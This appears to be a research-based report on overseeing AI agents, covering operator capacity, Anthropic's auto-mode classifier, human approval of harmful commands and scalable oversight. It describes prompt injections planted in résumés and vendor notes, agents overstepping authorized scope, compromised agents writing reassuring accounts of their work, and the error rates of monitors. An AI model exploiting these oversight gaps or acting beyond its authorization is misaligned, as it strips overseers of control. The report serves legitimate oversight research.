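In a simulation of an attack on enemy air defences, where one operator supervised four drones, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent. Most of that loss came from operators not noticing a problem. Monitoring by exception should shorten the queues and the time each interaction takes, but operators can still fail to notice that a drone needs help. In a highly automated system monitored this way, that failure alone cut capacity by 36 percent. These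 percentages come from one military simulation, so they shouldn't be applied to an office, but operators there seem likely to miss problems too.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Six purchasing agents would keep the buyer busy all the time. Four would take up 16 of every 24 minutes, or 67 percent, so four is a more sensible number to plan for. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo similarly suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

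### What happens when requests queue

The fan-out formula works best when agents need help in an orderly rotation, but real requests bunch together. Suppose an overseer can answer an average of 15 requests an hour, and $\lambda$ requests arrive each hour at random times. In the simplest queueing model, the average time between a request's arrival and its answer is $1/(15-\lambda)$ hours.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the overseer is busy | Average time to an answer |
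|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60% | 10 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 1 hour |
| 15 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Increasing the number of requests by a sixth, from 12 to 14, triples the delay. At 15, the overseer has just enough time on average, but the queue still grows without limit because she can't save idle minutes from a quiet spell for the next rush.

The model assumes that requests keep coming however far behind she falls. This fits a large fleet, or agents that respond to suppliers' emails, better than it fits the six agents above, which stop sending requests while they wait. But those six also do worse than the fan-out formula suggests. If the averages stay the same but the timing is random, each stop lasts nearly 10 minutes instead of 4.

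Overseers can answer requests faster if they share a queue. If two overseers each receive 12 requests an hour, a request takes 20 minutes on average, including the wait. If they pool the 24 requests and whoever is free takes the next one, the average falls to about 11 minutes. This works only if both understand all the agents' work, and a steel buyer and a software buyer may not.

Agents can also ask less often. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only intermittently and answers at most one question at a time. Only that person can answer some questions, but an agent could find the answers to others itself, for example in a program's tests or the history of past issues. An avoidable question saves one agent a search but may hold up another that can't continue without an answer, so what is best for one agent depends on what the others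 need. In the model, giving an agent more work that it can do without extra information can also lead it to ask sooner and increase the demand on the person, presumably because it can keep working while it waits.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

The AI company Anthropic uses its own Claude models as agents throughout its business. Its October 2026 study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, this ratio leaves out fully autonomous agents, so the total was higher.

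The study also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents write in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours is more than six million words. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of them.

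Much of this text is probably routine detail that isn't worth reading. But somebody has to decide which tenth to read, and the agents don't help much with that. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compares them to children, because a child who wants a juice box opened can sound just as alarmed as one who is bleeding.

Agents spend much of their time waiting, as the queue model suggests. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that waiting for a person accounted for 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. The share of employees' interactive sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. Some employees built agents to sort other agents' requests or review their output. This gives people less to read, but they still need to know how reliable those reviewers are.

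It isn't clear how much the waiting matters. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An agent that sits idle while its user is in a meeting may cost almost nothing, and stopping to wait is often the safe choice.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which makes and sells the agents and employs people who are probably better than most at using them. One employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything, so the agents may produce more text there than a firm with ordinary incentives would want. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the study compared engineers who had adopted agents with others who hadn't, and that its authors acknowledge the timing of adoption wasn't random. A larger gap for supervision is that the figures show how scarce attention was, but not how many harmful actions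 got through because nobody was looking.

### The San Francisco blackout

Unlike a coding agent, which can usually wait for an answer without harming anyone, a driverless car that stops to wait may block an ambulance. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. As a precaution, a car would sometimes also send a remote worker a request to confirm that its choice was safe.

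This had worked during smaller outages. Waymo's account of the event, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But many of them requested confirmation at about the same time, which created a backlog, and some waited for answers in streets that were already congested. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes.

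Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders, who were the people best placed to report blocked streets.

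A shortage of staff may not have been the only problem. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays spiral. He also noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free a particular car first to clear such a jam, but a queue that handles requests in order of arrival might leave that car until last.

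Staffing for average demand fails in these conditions because the requests are no longer independent. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars sends 100 requests an hour on an ordinary day, and the remote staff can clear 150 an hour. As long as the cars get into difficulty separately, the hourly number stays fairly close to 100 and the staff almost never fall far behind. A manager who looked at a year of records might conclude that the shift was too big. But if the power fails and every car sends one extra request within a few minutes, the staff have a backlog of 1,000. Ordinary requests keep arriving at 100 an hour, so the staff can reduce the backlog by only 50 an hour, and clearing it takes 20 hours, or 5 hours with twice the staff.

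The purchasing company could have the same trouble if a bank changed its payment format overnight and every agent stopped to ask what to do. The company therefore has to identify which events would affect all its agents at once, because it can learn almost nothing about them from average demand.

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars. It began sending them information about regional power outages so that they could cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights were out. In Ashby's terms, this amplifies the overseer, because one message about an outage can replace many separate confirmations. But a mistake in that message could affect the whole fleet at once, whereas a mistaken confirmation affects only one car.

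At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also created a system for deciding which problems to handle first and given its hotline staff more training. But it declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has for each car, or when it would increase its capacity, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge it could now handle.

### Rationing attention

If people can't check everything, the company has to choose what they check. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes this choice as a trade-off between the time and attention each interruption takes and the risk that an unchecked action is an error nobody can undo.

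Risk-based escalation sends the most dangerous actions to a person and lets the rest proceed. The company can rank actions by risk and reversibility, then set the threshold based on how much time its buyers have. A lower threshold catches more but lengthens the queue. In the table above, an overseer who receives 14 requests an hour instead of 9 takes six times as long to answer each one, including the urgent ones, unless she can pick those out. Since agents are poor judges of urgency, it is safer for the company to order the queue itself, based on what will happen while each request waits.

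Like any monitoring by exception, escalation can't reveal problems that the ranking misses. A fraudster who learns that buyers check every payment above €5,000 will send invoices for €4,900. So the company should also check a random sample of the actions below the threshold, to give each one some chance of reaching a person.

Suppose the company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and a buyer has time to check 70. She could check the 50 riskiest and 20 drawn at random from the remaining 1,950. After 15 working days she will have sampled 300 of these lower-risk actions. If $p$ is the share of lower-risk actions that are faulty, the probability that all 300 are sound is $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p = 1\%$ this is about 0.05. So if she finds no faults in the sample, she can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the lower-risk actions are faulty.

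This assumes that the agent behaved the same way throughout the 15 days and that the buyer recognises every fault she sees. If she misses half of them, the same clean sample shows only that the rate is below about 2 percent. Even a rate just under 1 percent would mean nearly 20 faulty actions a day, which may be tolerable if the typical fault is minor, such as a duplicate order for printer paper.

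The buyer can learn very little about rare disasters from the sample. Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 gives a thief access to the company's account. The agents would take such an action about three times during those 15 days, but the sample would have a 97 percent chance of including none of them. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the buyer would need about 30,000 checks without a fault, which would take her roughly six years at 20 a day. For dangers this rare, the company has to find out in advance which actions could cause them and put a gate in front of each one.

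## How well do people catch a harmful action when asked to approve it?

Requiring a person to approve dangerous actions protects the company only if that person refuses when they should. Experiments with AI agents suggest that people often approve harmful actions, and in the largest controlled experiment they nearly always did.

### The dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes a test of how well people handle these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded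 whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

The testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. An automated classifier, which checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier let through. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

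With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way. A bigger problem is that the task was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them, and people might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Some of the decline may also come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who blocks everything would catch every dangerous command.

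Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the result to justify making the classifier the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) notes that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the commands. But Willison, who worries a lot about the security of coding agents, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe.

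These limits make 13.6 percent a poor estimate of how well a treasurer would review a large bank transfer. But the treasurer would have to do much better than that before a company could rely on this kind of review.

### Tests with more harmful requests

People did better in tests where harmful requests were common. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The game warns players about threats, and about a third of the commands are threats. Players made 409,000 decisions in total, and the average player caught two-thirds of the threats.

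Players missed 12 percent of the obviously destructive commands, but 35 percent of the commands that went beyond the task, such as by reading stored passwords. The command they missed most often, `npm run analyze`, runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. Sixty-five percent of players approved it, even though a log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. Players also blocked many safe commands. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

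*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action refused 60 percent of the actions that overreached. But some of the approvals were reasonable. For example, 88 percent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

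In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45 percent of the malicious requests.

| Test | Harmful or excessive requests | Share of these that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 14% |
| scalex.dev's game | About a third | 66% |
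| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Half | 45% |

The tests differ in their participants, tasks and definitions of harm, so the table can't show that the rarity of harmful actions explains the low figure in the first row. But real work is more like the test in that row than the others. A buyer may go months without seeing a fraudulent payment, and she will get no warning when one arrives.

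### Inattention or monitoring by exception?

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate is weak evidence of how carefully they read, because if one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is more telling. They evidently do object when a decision shapes the work ahead. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as disliking the design, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

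Skipping the prompts can be reasonable. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes 30 seconds. A careful reader then reads for about 83 hours, or two working weeks, for every dangerous command she meets. That is worthwhile if the worst command could empty the company's bank account, but not if it could only delete a file she can restore. Because the prompts look much the same in both cases, a habit of skipping them when little is at stake can carry over to when a lot is.

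Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, which is close to monitoring by exception. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight.

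Developers' own accounts support both interpretations. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 21 percent said they approve by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. But 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible way to ration attention. People probably overstate how careful they are.

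The interruptions are limited evidence of vigilance, because danger wasn't among the common reasons for them. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Anthropic adds that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is unusually easy to test and review before release.

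A user who turns off every prompt and has no automated check to flag a harmful action will catch one only by happening to look at the right moment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the agent's actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. All 290 reports describe problems, so they don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

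Another Anthropic comparison suggests that manual approval isn't much of a safeguard either. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. But an AI model graded the harm, and people who use the classifier may differ from those who approve actions manually.

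Giving up step-by-step approval therefore looks sensible when people can test and undo the work and are reliably alerted to problems. Otherwise, it looks more like inattention. The February figures don't show how common each case is, because they measure interruptions, not how many harmful actions users caught.

### Why people miss things

One likely reason people miss harmful actions is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's advice about whom to hire. When the only warning was a static notice, people reported something unusual or questionable in 8.6 percent of cases. One participant said they checked the first few results and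 trusted the agent after those matched. Technical experts noticed slightly less than other users.

People also become less vigilant when they watch for something that almost never happens. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment fits this, but the testers may also have been learning from experience. Fifty safe prompts in a row are evidence that the next one will be safe, and people who act on that evidence will approve a rare dangerous command even if they aren't especially tired.

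People may also lack situation awareness, meaning an understanding of what the system has done, the current state of things and what is likely to happen next. Hossain and colleagues give an example that would fit the purchasing agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so even an alert reviewer fresh from a break would find nothing wrong with the request unless she knew what the agent had put in the file.

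The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the work they can and leave people to monitor the machine and handle whatever it can't. The operators then get little practice at the work but have to take over in the rare cases when something difficult goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than before.

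In 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and everyone on board died. A buyer may be similarly out of practice, with less at stake, if an agent has handled her invoices for two years and then passes her one it can't interpret.

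Better automation can still reduce harm overall, despite Bainbridge's irony. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 100 wrong and the buyer catches half of these errors, so one payment in 200 goes wrong. A better agent errs once in 1,000 payments, but the buyer is now out of practice and catches only a tenth of the errors. Even so, fewer than one payment in 1,000 goes wrong. But the buyer now adds very little protection, and the company would be mistaken to rely on her to catch the remaining errors, which may be the most expensive ones.

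### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that reviewing an agent's work requires critical thinking, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing, and that extended use of agents weakens all three because people do less of the work themselves and spend more time approving the agent's. People therefore become less able to oversee agents as they rely on them more.

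They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train the next model on it, a tired reviewer's approvals will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers will then find it easier to approve the next agent's actions without thinking, even if nobody intended that.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge a search engine's results, but have to authorise an agent's actions while its plan is already running. This distinction seems right, but it doesn't show how much people will adapt.

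Anthropic's experiment fits the claim that attention declines within a session. The evidence for lasting damage is less direct, because it comes largely from research into older automation and studies of people who use AI to write or make decisions. A more direct test would follow the same overseers for a year and test them with and without an agent. The feedback loop is a plausible warning about how developers might train agents, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

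Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) extends the argument from individuals to institutions. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they call for oversight that, on the available evidence, people can't provide. He argues that such policies can make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check its output, then blame that person when the algorithm fails.

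Green argues that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The second requirement would also make sense for the purchasing company. If the company says that a buyer's approval protects its payments, it should be able to say roughly what share of bad payments the buyer catches.

### What helps reviewers?

Yan's results suggest that asking people for fewer decisions isn't enough by itself. One group in that study set standing rules that told the assistant to go ahead, to ask, or never to act when it came to spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but the group stopped only 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 percent for people who reviewed every action one by one. The group with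 standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

The groups are hard to compare because Yan later recruited extra people only for the one with standing rules. People also spent only about two minutes making decisions in the whole session, too little to show whether fewer prompts would reduce fatigue over a working day. But the "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered, without needing anyone's attention. If the company already knows it doesn't want an action, forbidding it is safer than asking a buyer each time.

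Showing people better evidence when they are asked to approve an action has more support. Hossain and colleagues compared four displays, using a monitor that recorded what the agent's tools did instead of relying on the agent's description.

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
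| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display would show that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows, and the reviewer could open the records behind it. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final step, from 33 to 24 percent, could be due to chance. The study also had no version in which the agent itself supplied the same evidence, so it doesn't show how much independence itself helped. The case for independence is still strong, because an agent compromised by an attacker can write a reassuring account of its own work.

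A buyer who checks 70 requests a day would need about 39 minutes with the last display and 19 with the first. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment in which an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

Warnings work better when they interrupt people's work. In Li and colleagues' study, the share of people who noticed something odd rose from 8.6 percent with a static notice to 25 percent with interrupting alerts. The alerts helped most when checking was easy. For an agent that searched the web, the share rose from 10 to 50 percent, but for one that planned trips it rose only from 8 to 15 percent. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing the warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was careful.

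Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors, or "canaries", to check whether reviewers catch them. Airports already do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a very large canary test, so the method can measure how well people review an agent. The experiment didn't test whether regular canaries would keep reviewers alert.

If the company planted two harmless false invoices a day among the requests a buyer reviews, it would have 40 results after 20 working days. If she caught 30, her true catch rate would probably be between 60 and 90 percent. That estimate is rough, but far better than assuming she catches everything. As in Anthropic's test, approving a planted request must have no effect. The company should also decide in advance how it will use the results, because Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such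 monitoring to grade staff.

Rotation, breaks and regular practice have the least direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues take them from research on fatigue and automation in other fields, including aviation and medicine, and don't test them on people who oversee AI agents. Pilots practise handling failures in simulators, and Li and colleagues suggest something similar for users of agents. Over 90 percent of their participants who noticed an attack after stronger warnings said they would be more careful in future, but the study didn't check whether they were. As a precaution, each buyer could still handle a few suppliers without the agent every month, which would take little effort. It would keep her familiar with honest invoices, and the company would have someone who could do the work if it had to switch the agent off.

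## Can automated reviewers stand between people and agents?

An automated reviewer is a program, usually built on another language model, that checks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. People write the rules it applies and see only the cases it refuses or can't settle. This lets the purchasing company require approval for every payment without needing a buyer to review each one. But the company still has to find out how often the reviewer is wrong, and whether it makes the same mistakes as the buyer.

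### How Anthropic's auto mode works

The best-documented example is auto mode, the Claude Code setting that uses the classifier from the tester experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the design. The agent may read files and edit those in its project folder without the classifier's review, since version control can undo a bad edit. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless the user has written a narrow rule that permits them.

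The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the output of the agent's tools, where an outsider could plant instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier got worse at catching agents that did more than the user had authorised. A version that read only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

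A payment reviewer built this way would read the buyer's instruction and the proposed transfer but ignore the agent's assurance that the supplier had confirmed its bank details. It wouldn't read the invoice either, so it couldn't tell whether the agent had copied the account number or made it up. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation to protect against planted instructions.

Anthropic's documentation divides the rules into hard and soft ones. The one built-in hard rule forbids sending private data or secrets to outsiders, and the classifier should refuse to allow this even if the user asks for it. To go ahead, the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Soft rules cover actions such as production releases and force-pushes, which overwrite a program's shared history. Users can authorise one of these actions by naming it exactly, as in "force-push this branch". A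 general request such as "clean up the repo" isn't enough to authorise a force-push.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In March, if nobody was there to ask, Claude Code ended the run when it reached the limit. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent kept working in unattended runs, although the blocked action still didn't run. A company that leaves agents running overnight therefore needs a separate alarm for repeated blocks, which may be the first sign of trouble.

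### False alarms and misses

The classifier works in two stages. A quick check approves or blocks each action, and blocks when in doubt. A slower check then reasons about only the blocked actions and can approve them. This reduces false alarms, but it also lets through some actions that the quick check was right to block.

| Anthropic's test, March 2026 | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
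| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user authorised, missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out private data, missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose a payment reviewer had the same error rates, and the purchasing company's agents took 2,000 actions a day, two of them harmful. Using both checks, the reviewer would raise about eight false alarms a day and usually catch at least one of the harmful actions. A buyer could examine ten cases properly, but not 2,000. The quick check alone would catch slightly more harmful actions but raise about 170 false alarms. Even with both checks, most alerts would be false, and the buyer might get used to dismissing them.

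The 17 percent comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

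Outside testing led to some improvement. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the systems it protects. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The retest included attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Among these, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. The gain therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. These figures don't show how often the classifier fails in ordinary work, where deliberate attacks are much rarer.

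An independent test had worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the task. OpenAI Codex's reviewer approved 78 of 84 such actions, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35.

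In 132 of these 143 cases, the agent broke a rule that nobody had stated. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old test files without saying that other people's files were off limits. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the reviewers missed 8–26 percent of the same actions, down from 67–92 percent, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help. When the agents redid the whole tasks with the limits stated, they never proposed an action that broke them.

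The benchmark deliberately leaves its limits vague, and Yang and colleagues took the sentences they added to state them from the answer key. A buyer writing her own limits would forget some. Reviewers can also fail to apply a limit they have recognised. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk, then approved 16 of them, mostly because the damage looked small or reversible.

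*The Oversight Gap* (2026) also found that clear instructions can matter more than capability. Nine language models averaged 61 percent, not far above chance, at spotting a simple mismatch that a 20-line program could detect perfectly. They scored almost 100 percent once they were told what to compare. So a company that tells an agent to "buy steel for the new plant" should also tell the agent and its reviewer which suppliers the agent may use, which account it may pay from and how much it may spend.

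### What does a second reviewer add?

If a reviewer misses 10 percent of harmful actions, adding another that also misses 10 percent sounds like a large improvement. How much it helps depends on what the second reviewer does with the actions that the first one misses:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

Suppose a company uses two automated reviewers, and each misses 10 percent of the actions it should stop. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90 percent of what the first misses, and together they miss 1 percent. If they fail on exactly the same actions, they miss 10 percent together. The company can't tell which is true from their separate error rates, so it has to test both reviewers on the same cases.

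The tester experiment did this for people and Anthropic's classifier. People caught 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, or 14.6 percent, but only 6 of the 116 that it let through, or 5.2 percent. If either could have refused a command, together they would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, raising the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent. If their errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116, for a combined rate of 90.5 percent. The overlap in errors therefore lowered the combined rate somewhat, but people would have added little anyway because they caught so few dangerous commands overall.

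This calculation also assumes that a person reviews everything. In auto mode, the user would never be asked about the 116 commands the classifier approved, but may be asked about some of those it blocked and can let them through. If people approved blocked commands as readily as the testers did, only 137 of the 1,053 (13 percent) would stay blocked. People would probably check a command more carefully if they knew the classifier had refused it, but the experiment didn't test this. The company should still use hard rules for its worst cases, so that a tired buyer can't approve them.

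A second language model may also miss the problems that the first one misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors also overlapped with those of another kind of automated judge. A reviewer from a different developer is probably better than a second copy of the first model, but the purchasing company shouldn't assume that the two models' errors are independent. Phoning the supplier or capping daily payments at the bank is likely to add more protection, because these checks fail for different reasons.

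Adding reviewers also increases the number of legitimate requests that are refused. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on 1,215 access requests with known answers. The best one wrongly approved only 1 of the 448 forbidden requests. Adding a second reviewer that could also refuse requests removed that error, so a company that measured only the forbidden requests would have considered it an improvement. But the second reviewer also rejected 171 legitimate requests that the first had allowed.

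Jing and colleagues also found that a broken reviewer can look like a strict one. In one setup, a small model blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of those blocks happened only because its answers were in an unusable format. The model also let through just 10 of the 80 legitimate requests. So the company should test a reviewer on genuine invoices too, and record why the reviewer stopped each payment.

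### Can a weaker reviewer judge a stronger agent?

Auto mode's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, even if a more capable model is doing the work. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. In the paper's experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable language model outperformed both the model alone and their own unaided work. A weak overseer can therefore benefit from an unreliable model's help, at least when the model isn't trying to mislead anyone.

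In a proposed method called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. Many of the human judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A buyer who asks the purchasing agent to explain its own payment is in much the same position as those judges, which is another reason for a reviewer to ignore the agent's explanations.

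Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it, and they rate both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score at the game is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

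$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal scores give the overseer a 50 percent chance, and a score 400 points lower gives it 1 chance in 11.

Engels and colleagues distinguish skill at a particular game from general ability, which they measured using a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until the system is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing left to gain. Skill can rise faster for the overseer or for the opponent.

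The estimates in the table also allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Smaller steps are usually easier, but every step has to succeed. For example, if three steps each have a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 73 percent.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Whose skill rises faster with general ability | Estimated success when the final opponent is 400 points ahead |
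|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, success generally keeps falling as the gap grows beyond 400 points.

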